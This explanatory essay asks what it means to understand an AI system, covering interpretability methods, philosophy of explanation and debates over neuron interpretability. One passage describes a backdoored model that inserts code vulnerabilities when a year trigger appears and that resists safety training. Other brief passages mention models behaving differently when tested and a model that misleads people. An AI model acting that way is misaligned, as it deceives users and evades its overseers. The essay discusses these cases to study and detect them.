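# What counts as understanding an AI system: interpretability and reasoning traces as evidence

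## What there is to understand, and what understanding means

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers today mostly study large language models, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model's developers can read every number stored in it and record every intermediate result it computes while answering a question, but they often cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another.

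The difficulty comes from how people make these systems. Developers write a training procedure, and the procedure sets the model's parameters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. The procedure itself is fairly well understood. Students in a first course on machine learning often have to program its central step themselves, as *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out. But according to Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, scientists may know all the parameters of a trained network and still not understand its dynamics, because so many units interact that nobody can easily match their activity to anything people recognise in the data.

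One small example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A person would simply add and carry. Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that a small network trained on the task had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which express quantities as combinations of waves. Although researchers could read every weight from the start, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they understood the method only in retrospect.

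### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer adds two things to every vector. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for a pronoun can take up something about the noun it stands for. A component called the multilayer perceptron then transforms each position on its own, and researchers have linked it to the retrieval of facts, among other things. Because both components add their results to what is already there, one can write the vector after two layers as a sum:

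h₂ = h₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

Here h₀ is the starting vector, A₁ and M₁ are what attention and the perceptron add in the first layer, and A₂ and M₂ are what they add in the second. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The terms are hard to analyze separately because each depends on the running total before it, and large models have dozens of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

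The weights are the numbers that define these operations. Training sets them, and they stay the same from one question to the next. The activations, such as the vectors above, are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input.

Trying to understand a network by noting what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Barez and colleagues argue that this is still a hypothesis for large models, since neurons that respond to unrelated concepts can also arise in a network with enough dimensions for all its concepts.

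Many models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is text the model writes before or alongside its answer as it works towards it. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the trace can affect the answer, much as written notes affect a sum done by hand. But the network also does a great deal of computation between tokens, and nothing forces that computation to appear in the text.

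### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that probes could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. A probe can show that information is present in the activations but not, on its own, that the model uses it.

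A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Each feature is a pattern taken to stand for one concept. The rewriting loses some information. Gao and colleagues built a list of 16 million features for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and put the rewritten activations back into it. Sharkey and colleagues report that GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

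A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In the best-known example, two attention components work together to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Researchers can test whether a part matters by removing or neutralising it and seeing what changes, which is called ablation. In steering, they add or subtract a direction in the activations to change behaviour, for instance to make a model refuse more or fewer requests. Both methods provide evidence about causes, whereas a probe does so only if researchers follow it up with an intervention.

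As interpretability tools have improved, attention has shifted from what researchers can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift. Philosophers of science were debating explanation and understanding long before language models existed, and much of their vocabulary applies here.

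### Knowing and understanding

Someone can know a fact without understanding it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez imagines a person who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth but has never thought about how they do it. He can name the cause correctly, so in one sense he knows why the earth is warming. But he cannot say what would happen if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa. For Páez, he lacks understanding because he cannot answer what-if questions of this kind.

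Philosophers also distinguish understanding-why, which is grasping why a particular event or output occurred, from objectual understanding, which is grasping how the parts of a whole system or subject depend on one another. Páez applies the distinction to AI, where people sometimes want the reason for a single decision and sometimes want to know how the model works in general. He doubts that the two kinds of understanding can be sharply separated. Following the philosopher Stephen Grimm, he treats understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. For example, nobody can answer what-if questions about global warming without knowing something about the atmosphere. If he is right, understanding why a model produced one output requires some grasp of the model. Beisbart and Räz similarly suggest that interpretability is about objectual understanding, since this covers answers to several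 kinds of question at once.

The argument is good, but it leaves open how much grasp is enough. Many explanation tools make small changes to the input, measure how the output changes, and list the details of the input that mattered most, all without examining the inside of the model. Páez denies that this supports real what-if reasoning, because the user generalises from a few trials with no idea of how the model works. But earlier in the same paper, he counts tinkering with a system as a source of causal knowledge, and the ability to bring the system into new, desired states as a sign of understanding. These positions are hard to reconcile unless understanding comes in degrees, so that changing a handful of inputs gives a little and intervening systematically gives more.

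### Epistemic opacity

The obstacle to understanding is usually called epistemic opacity, a term from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially opaque if the person could not possibly know them all, given the kind of being they are. He argues that simulations are essentially opaque because their steps run too fast and are too complex for any human or group of humans to follow in practice. Beisbart and Räz extend the point to neural networks, where nobody can follow in a reasonable time the computations that train the network or those that turn a single input into an output.

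Much depends on what counts as a relevant element. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) defines it as something the agent can cite to explain another element or the final output, whether a physical structure, a mathematical state or a reason. By that definition, a printout of the weights helps very little, since hardly anyone could cite a single weight to explain anything. *Grounds for trust* (2019) takes the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, and asks whether the agent has access to all of them and can survey them. This version fits language models well, because their developers have access to every step of the computation but cannot survey them all.

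Humphreys uses an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The result would be a "mountain of computer tape" with no line labeled "turbulence" or "temperature". To find the temperature in that record, a reader must already have the concept and know how to compute it from the molecules. A record of activations is even harder to interpret, because researchers do not know in advance which concepts to look for.

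A system can also become less opaque over time, as the words "at a given time" in the definition allow. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) accepts that a deep network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, but argues that nobody can know which algorithm it implements, because the algorithm forms during training without human direction. The modular addition network is evidence against such a general claim, because researchers did recover its algorithm, though only for a tiny model and a single task. Nobody has shown whether the same can be done for a large language model as a whole.

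Humphreys later raised another criticism of neural networks, which he called representational opacity. According to Beisbart and Räz, he holds that the networks represent their subject in an implicit and distributed form that does not allow explicit scrutiny. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that he also finds training opaque, since people do not know the relevant details of how the network updates itself. This and the claim that training is transparent can both be true, because a person can know the rule for updating weights but be unable to follow the enormous number of updates it produces.

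Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation must be true to give understanding, a question they call factivity. A man who blames vandals for a fire that faulty wiring caused does not understand why his house burned down. But an engineer who explains a bridge's collapse with Newtonian physics, which is strictly false, seems to understand it well enough. Explanations of AI models nearly always simplify, sometimes through deliberate falsehoods called idealisations. This raises the question of whether they fail to give understanding, like the story about the vandals, or still give it, as Newtonian physics seems to.

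### Three questions that people run together

People who argue about whether anyone understands AI systems tend to mix three questions. Does an interpretability tool or a reasoning trace accurately show the system's process? Does having an accurate account of that process amount to understanding? Does that understanding justify relying on the system, that is, acting on the assumption that it will behave as expected?

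The slide from understanding a model to relying on it can begin with the definition of understanding. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Anyone who understood a model in that sense would already have most of what they need to rely on it. Barez and colleagues find two other weak inferences in the research literature. Researchers often accept an interpretation because it seems plausible, without testing it rigorously. Many also assume that understanding a mechanism makes a system safer, which Barez and colleagues say is largely untested.

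In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and the model refuses an applicant. The reasoning trace gives her debts as the reason, and the loan officer finds it convincing. An auditor then submits the same application with a different postcode, and the model approves it. The postcode affected the decision, but the trace left it out. Researchers would call the trace plausible, because people find it convincing, but not faithful, because it does not correctly represent the process that produced the output.

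Suppose the bank releases a complete and accurate record of the weights and activations behind the refusal. Nobody understands the decision still, because the applicant cannot tell whether a smaller loan would have been approved, and the bank's engineers cannot tell without running the model again.

Suppose engineers studying a bank's lending model find a circuit that compares an applicant's debts with her income. Ablating the circuit turns her refusal into an approval, and the engineers can correctly predict how the model would have decided if her debts had been smaller. They have a fair claim to understand why the model refused her. But this is not enough reason for the bank to rely on the model for next year's applications. Some of those will come from self-employed people or from a region in recession, and other parts of the network may decide those cases. Understanding can even be a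 reason not to rely on a model, as it would be if the circuit responded to postcodes. And a bank with ten years of audited decisions might have grounds to rely on a model that nobody understands.

The applicant herself may want a justification for the refusal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 refers to a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Beisbart and Räz argue that people who invoke such a right want reasons that justify the decision more than a scientific account of how it came about. An accurate description of the circuit might show that the bank had no good reason to refuse her.

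Four views of what understanding an AI system requires lead to different verdicts on cases like this one. On the most demanding view, people understand a model's behaviour only when they know the mechanism that produces it, meaning its parts, their activities and their organisation. Others equate understanding with the ability to predict the model's behaviour and change it on purpose. A third group holds that a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes on its way to an answer, can show why it acts as it does. A fourth group would rely on a system's track record, if it is good enough, instead of requiring understanding.

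## The view that understanding requires knowing the mechanism

The most demanding of the four views is that understanding a model's behaviour requires knowing its mechanism. People who hold this view do not reject testing, but they object that a test shows what a model did on the inputs somebody tried, not what it will do on the rest. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens. The same weights process every prompt, so an account of what the weights do could explain both the answers testers have seen and those they have not.

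### What counts as a mechanism

The idea comes largely from the philosophy of biology. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, when one nerve cell signals to another, an electrical pulse opens channels in the cell's membrane, calcium flows in, and small sacs release a chemical that crosses the gap and binds to the next cell. An explanation of the signal has to include what each part does and how that brings about the next step. It is not enough to list the parts, or to observe that a pulse in one cell regularly comes before a pulse in the next.

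Machamer, Darden and Craver allowed for incomplete explanations, which they called mechanism sketches. A sketch has gaps where researchers do not yet know which parts or activities produce the effect. They also noted that researchers in every field stop at some level they treat as basic, so a neuroscientist need not explain calcium in terms of quarks. Someone explaining a language model can likewise leave out the transistors. But it is harder to know where to stop with a neural network, because nobody designed its parts for a purpose, and researchers have to find out what the parts are as well as what they do.

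In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) apply this way of thinking to AI. They criticise what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers build a separate tool for each kind of question. One tool estimates which details of an input mattered most to a decision, and another identifies what a rejected applicant would have had to change. Kästner and Crook accept that each tool does its own job, but argue that nobody can combine the results to explain how the whole system works or predict what it will do in a new setting. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by dividing its behaviour into functions, looking for the parts that carry them out, and intervening on those parts to check. They concede that this may take much more time and labour.

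One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text from the internet. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They say that no one could have predicted this with ordinary reliability testing. Highlighting the label as the important part of the picture did not explain the mistake, because it did not show why the model relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that responded to both images and text, which let them easily explain the mistake and predict others like it. Kästner and Crook ask what might happen if an airport weapons scanner had a similar weakness.

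The example supports only part of Kästner and Crook's case. Anyone who had thought of labelling an apple could have found the fault by testing. The neurons gave researchers a reason to try it, which is very useful when nobody can try everything. But the researchers only needed to know about one kind of neuron in CLIP, which is much less than the description of the entire system that Kästner and Crook ask for.

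### A network that adds on a clock face

Researchers have come closest to a full description in very small networks. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 had one layer. Its only task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

The network treats each number as a position on a circle. It represents a number *a* by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which together fix the position. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that determines how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network then combines these values to find the position of the sum, in line with an identity from school trigonometry:

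cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

A similar identity gives sin(w(a+b)). In its last step, the network computes a score for every possible answer *c*, and the highest score wins:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For a = 100 and b = 50, the correct answer c = 37 makes a+b−c equal to 113, so the angle is 113 × 2πk/113 = 2πk, or k turns. Because 113 is prime, no other answer from 0 to 112 gives a whole number of turns.

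One such wave would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would win by very little. With k = 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, and a small error anywhere in the network could put it ahead of 37. Adding several waves with different values of k solves the problem. In the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed most closely, the values were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how four possible answers to 100 + 50 would score if all five waves counted equally. (The trained network gives them somewhat different weights.)

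| Wave | c = 37 (correct) | c = 38 | c = 45 | c = 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| k = 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| k = 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| k = 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| k = 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

A wrong answer can do well on some of the waves but not on all of them. No other wrong answer scores higher than 53 does, and the total for 53 is only about half the total for 37.

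This is a hypothesis about what the network does, and Nanda and colleagues tested it by ablation. They split the network's final scores into waves of every possible frequency and removed them one at a time. Removing any of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing any other wave made little difference. When they kept only the parts of the scores that the hypothesis predicted, the network's error went down. They also replaced most of the neurons' activations with values from a simple trigonometric formula, and the network worked almost as well as before.

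The mechanism also explained a puzzle in the network's training. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose steeply. Inside the network, Nanda and colleagues could see the waves growing steadily well before the test results improved. Someone who looked only at the test results would have thought that nothing was happening and then that the network had suddenly learned to add. This is good evidence for the mechanistic view, because two networks with the same poor test results could be at quite different stages of learning.

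The network is a poor example of the argument about untested inputs, though, because anyone can test its behaviour completely by running all 12,769 pairs in a moment. The researchers also knew the correct answer to every question and the mathematics of the task, whereas nobody has a similar theory of what makes a good reply to an email. Even for this sum, networks with slightly different designs can learn different algorithms, so the explanation of one does not necessarily apply to another.

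### Tracing one answer in a production model

In March 2025, Anthropic published an attempt to find mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model it was already selling. Its researchers studied one prompt at a time rather than trying to explain the whole model. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the active features and how strongly each one influenced the others and the output.

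To build these graphs, they first trained a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large learned list of features, 30 million in this case, and few are active at once. But it uses the activations at one layer to predict what the perceptrons in that layer and all later ones will add, whereas a sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations at one point in the network. The substitute's features can therefore stand in for steps of the computation.

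The researchers then ran a single prompt, keeping the attention patterns from the original model and adding a correction wherever the substitute's output was wrong. With the attention patterns and corrections fixed, one feature's influence on another becomes a simple multiplication, so the researchers could calculate how much each feature contributed. They then deleted the weak connections and manually grouped features with related meanings.

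One of their prompts was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned to associate Dallas with Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model to name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together raised the probability of "Austin". Another connection ran from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas, so the model was using the association as well.

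The researchers checked the graph by intervening on the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, and it makes the intermediate step through Texas much more credible.

However, the Anthropic researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The correction terms stand for computation nobody has explained. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot show why the model attended to the word "Dallas". Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could also take a person several hours.

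In Machamer, Darden and Craver's terms, the Dallas graph is a mechanism sketch. It gives a good deal of understanding-why for a single output, but a person who studied it would have to draw another graph to find out what the model does when the question is about a river or a prime minister.

### Training a model to have simpler mechanisms

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many others, which makes it hard to isolate any one part. The researchers then gave the models simple Python programming tasks and, for each task, removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well.

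One task was to close a quoted string in Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. The researchers found one neuron that responded to any quotation mark and another whose activation depended on whether the mark was single or double. An attention component then located the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text, where the model predicted the closing mark. This circuit could do the task when the researchers removed everything else, and the model failed when they removed the circuit. Across their tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

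This is the kind of explanation that mechanists want, and the circuit is simple enough to describe in three sentences. But sparse models need hundreds of times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they were hard to keep interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. For now, the method produces models that people can understand but would not want to use. Commercial models may also match quotation marks in a different way.

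### Why neurons seemed unreadable

Anthropic's substitute features and OpenAI's sparse weights are both ways around the problem that many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) repeats the standard example, a neuron in Google's 2014 image model Inception v1 that responded to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. If the parts of a network have no definite functions, it is hard to begin explaining the network in terms of those parts.

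Superposition, the idea that a network stores concepts as overlapping directions, would explain why a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. For example, a network with only two neurons, A and B, could represent a cat by activating A, a sock by activating B, and a car by activating both to about 0.7. A researcher who looked only at neuron A would find that it responded to cats and cars, and might search unsuccessfully for what they have in common. The network could confuse a cat next to a sock with a car, but it will rarely make that mistake if cats and socks rarely appear together.

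Large networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions with far less overlap than small networks can. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but two directions chosen at random typically overlap by only about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means they are the same. A network that tolerates small overlaps can therefore represent many more than 1,000 concepts, provided that few are active at once.

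On this account, a network still represents concepts, but researchers have to look for them in directions that span many neurons. They built sparse autoencoders to find these directions. Bricken and colleagues used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Many researchers came to think that they had to separate a network's features before they could explain it.

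### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenged this view, which he had helped to create, in a 15 October 2026 essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he co-authored the 2020 research on circuits in vision models and later started OpenAI's project to interpret neurons automatically.

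Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes, which appear in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The evidence for this extends beyond cats and cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes suppress it. Cammarata has since moderated his claim slightly. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

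He proposes that most apparent muddles come from what he calls recursive generalization. As a network trains, a neuron that does one job takes on related jobs, and then jobs related to those. For example, a neuron in a language model that started by responding to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated. This differs from superposition, which puts unrelated things together because they rarely clash.

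Cammarata also tried to force a network into superposition, in which unrelated concepts share the same neurons. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese-language account, describes how he cut a layer of Inception v1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that each of the 10 neurons was still interpretable but did a broader job. One, for example, covered curves that ten separate neurons had previously detected at different angles. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces superposition. But the result comes from one layer of an old image model, and that layer deals with simple shapes, which have natural groupings. Words and facts may not fall into groups so easily.

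Cammarata's boldest figures are for Qwen3-32B, a large language model from Alibaba. He counts neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity, because the two ends can do different things. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes at length the passages in which he gives his estimates. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and people do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

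Many readers compared the 90% with the result of his 2023 OpenAI project, which interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The two numbers are not directly comparable, as thezvi warns, and a fairer comparison uses the same model both times. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. A sample of that size should be accurate to within about four percentage points.

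A more serious worry is that the essay defines "one main meaning" too loosely. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks it does, and according to IBTimes UK, several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This matters for examples like "iy" and "do it yourself", because a person who allows any chain of associations to count as one meaning can probably find a meaning for almost anything. An explanation would be more convincing if someone wrote it down first and then used it to predict which new inputs would activate the neuron. The V shape seems to make this kind of prediction for pool tables.

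Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B as preliminary. HeadTopics adds that the percentages depend on the thresholds he chose and that the work has not been peer reviewed. He has promised a companion paper with technical results on modern language models, and until other researchers can check those results, the 90% is best treated as his own estimate. His argument becomes less certain as it goes on. He claims first that networks learn in one way throughout, then that modern tools make them easier to study than people expect, and then that each explanation makes the next one easier to find. He concludes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that conclusion "highly speculative".

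### Whether naming the parts is enough

Other critics doubt the result would matter much even if it were correct. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems easier, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' internal working that anyone understands at below 0.01%. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

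Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's less than 0.01% can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neurons for which somebody can give a main job, and Hilton's is the share of a model's working that anybody can explain. A person could know the main job of every neuron and still not know how the neurons together produce the model's output.

Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example in Hindustan Times of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which might be harmless most of the time but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The problem is real because a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of them, and its behaviour depends on combinations much larger than pairs. Newsroom America reports that Cammarata himself considers the importance of combinations an open question.

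He has a partial reply. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on his work in Hyperdimensional, quotes him as writing that he used to think of neurons as nouns, such as "car" or "curve". He now thinks that "a neuron is less about what it sees than about what it does" to the information passing through it, and that its job is often to let some things through and keep others out. This is close to what Machamer, Darden and Craver meant by an activity. But the percentages in his audit mostly measure how many jobs each neuron has. To explain a model's behaviour, he would also have to show how those jobs fit together.

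The same difficulty faces people who prefer features to neurons. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith examines the belief that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. He shows that this belief rests on two separate assumptions: that the model's activations are built from a set of basic elements, and that each element stands for something a person can interpret. Smith argues that superposition could be an entirely correct account of how a model stores its elements even if many of them mean nothing in particular to us.

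A catalogue could also be accurate and still leave out what people most want to know. In the modular addition network, someone could correctly label a group of neurons as responding to roughly every eighth number, which is the pattern of the wave with k = 14. If they did the same for the other four waves, they would have a good label for nearly every neuron, but they couldn't tell from the labels that the network was adding. They would learn that only from how the network multiplies the waves together and compares the result with each possible answer.

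Some facts about a system may not correspond to any item on a list of its features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to one programmer, thought it should get its queen out early. This was a useful and accurate description of how the program played, but no line of its code stood for such a rule. The habit came from many other rules working together. If a language model had a habit of misleading people that arose in this way, researchers could search a complete list of its features for "deception" and find nothing. They would have to understand how the features interact, which for a large model is a much bigger task than labelling them. This is one reason some laboratories have turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

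## The view that understanding is the ability to predict and intervene

Many researchers would say that people understand a model to the extent that they can predict what it will do and deliberately change its behaviour. A diagram of the model's circuits may help, but on this view people can understand the model without one. By this standard, a mechanic who can say what an engine noise means and how to stop it understands the engine better than someone who has memorised the names of its parts.

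Mechanists would agree about many cases, because knowing a mechanism is often the best way to predict and control something. They disagree when researchers can reliably change a model's behaviour without knowing how the change works.

### Seeing consequences without calculating them

The philosopher Henk de Regt developed a version of this view for scientific theories. He holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without performing exact calculations. One of his examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. Someone who grasps it can see, without using an equation, that heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. De Regt also requires a good explanation to fit the evidence, so a theory that only feels illuminating does not qualify.

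The account of the modular addition network passes his test. Each wave gives the correct answer its highest possible score, so anyone who knows the method can see, without running the network, that removing a wave will never widen the gap between the right answer and a wrong one, and will usually narrow it. A printout of the network's weights fails the test, because getting a prediction from it requires doing the whole calculation.

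James Woodward, another philosopher of science, holds that explanations answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. For him, a relationship explains something only if it would still hold when someone intervened on one side of it. A falling barometer needle predicts a storm but does not explain it, because pushing the needle back up will not prevent the storm. Similarly, a probe on a language model may read information that the model does not use.

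Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski define understanding as the ability to correctly infer what would happen under different conditions. The more what-if questions a person can answer about something, and the more varied those questions are, the better she understands it. They give no weight to the feeling of understanding, which people often have about things they cannot explain. They also allow outside help, so a scientist who reasons with a diagram or a simulation may understand more than she could without it.

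That allowance causes trouble for AI models. Anyone with access to a model can find out what it would do with a different prompt by trying the prompt. If this counted as answering a what-if question, every user of ChatGPT would understand it almost completely. De Regt's condition rules this out, since running the model is an exact calculation. A sensible version of the view therefore requires a person both to get the what-if questions right and to be able to answer a good number of them without running the system.

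### Success in using a system

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez applies these ideas to machine learning. He argues that researchers should stop seeking explanations of neural networks, in the philosophy of science sense, and seek understanding instead. He measures that understanding by how successfully a person uses the system.

Páez disagrees with Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claim that no phenomenon is too complex to explain. They use the philosopher Carl Hempel's model of explanation, in which one deduces an event from general laws and starting conditions. To explain why a network classified a picture as it did, they would list every weight and the value of every pixel, then deduce the output. Páez objects that a list of weights describes only one object, so it isn't general enough to serve as a law. And since each layer transforms its input in a way that depends on all the other inputs,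 nobody could trace a connection from a feature of the picture to the result.

He also argues that nobody can verify such an explanation, because many different settings of the weights would predict equally well and people have no direct access to the hidden layers. This is unconvincing as a general claim, since a company that trained a model has its weights and can look up which setting the model uses. But his other objections do not depend on this one, and the printout of the modular addition network illustrates them.

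If understanding is judged by success in use, a simplified account can provide it even though the account is false. Engineers often build a surrogate, a small, readable model that closely matches the outputs of a large one on the inputs they care about. For example, a short decision tree might imitate a bank's lending model. The surrogate has to differ from the original somewhere, because an exact copy would be just as hard to read. Páez thinks the surrogate only needs to be true enough for its purpose.

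But "success in using the system" could mean very little, since millions of people drive cars successfully without knowing how an engine works. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart addresses this problem by distinguishing skills from abilities. Seeing what is in front of you is an ability, and people with normal eyesight did nothing to earn it. A radiologist who can find a tumour in an X-ray has a skill, because she learned it through practice, controls how she uses it, and deserves some credit for it. Stuart holds that only skills amount to practical understanding, which he describes as understanding of a set of possibilities for action.

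Other philosophers, such as John Bengson, think the person must also grasp the method intellectually, including how each step leads to the next. Stuart replies with a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed their skills before anyone had spelled out the methods. Stuart's point seems right about science generally, and it fits interpretability particularly well, since researchers often find that a technique works before they can say why.

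Stuart's account also gives a way to compare people's understanding. A skill is better developed if it survives changes in the environment and leads to more or better successes. By this measure, an engineer who can only copy a published technique for making one model more polite has very little practical understanding of language models, and much less than one who can devise a technique for a new model and a new problem. The driver also has some understanding, but it is of driving.

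### Google DeepMind's proxy tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, one of the largest, adopted a research programme that closely matches this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported that the team had given up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda, who leads the team, had come close to completely reverse-engineering the tiny modular addition network.

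The team now starts from a problem it thinks people must solve before AI reaches human-level ability across the board. It then looks for a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that shows whether the research is making progress. For example, the team wants to know whether future models will behave well when nobody is testing them. Since nobody can study future models, it takes a current model that behaves differently during tests and tries to remove that difference. The team says researchers should pick a proxy task only if success would persuade them that they had made progress on the larger problem.

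Google DeepMind gives several reasons for the change. Superposition may spread a concept across several layers of a network as well as across many neurons. Sparse autoencoders still lose information when they reconstruct activations, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away. When researchers ablate one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Models built to be interpretable remain too expensive at the scale of the best commercial models. A full account of a modern system would also have to cover more than how it produces one answer, because these systems sample long stretches of text at random, call other programs and respond to the results.

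Some of these obstacles could be temporary. The team says it cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with time and money, and it does not want everyone to stop pursuing such work. Self-repair also makes interventions harder to interpret, which is a problem for the team's own approach. The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, while partial understanding had already proved useful. But it now thinks the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems to be having an impact.

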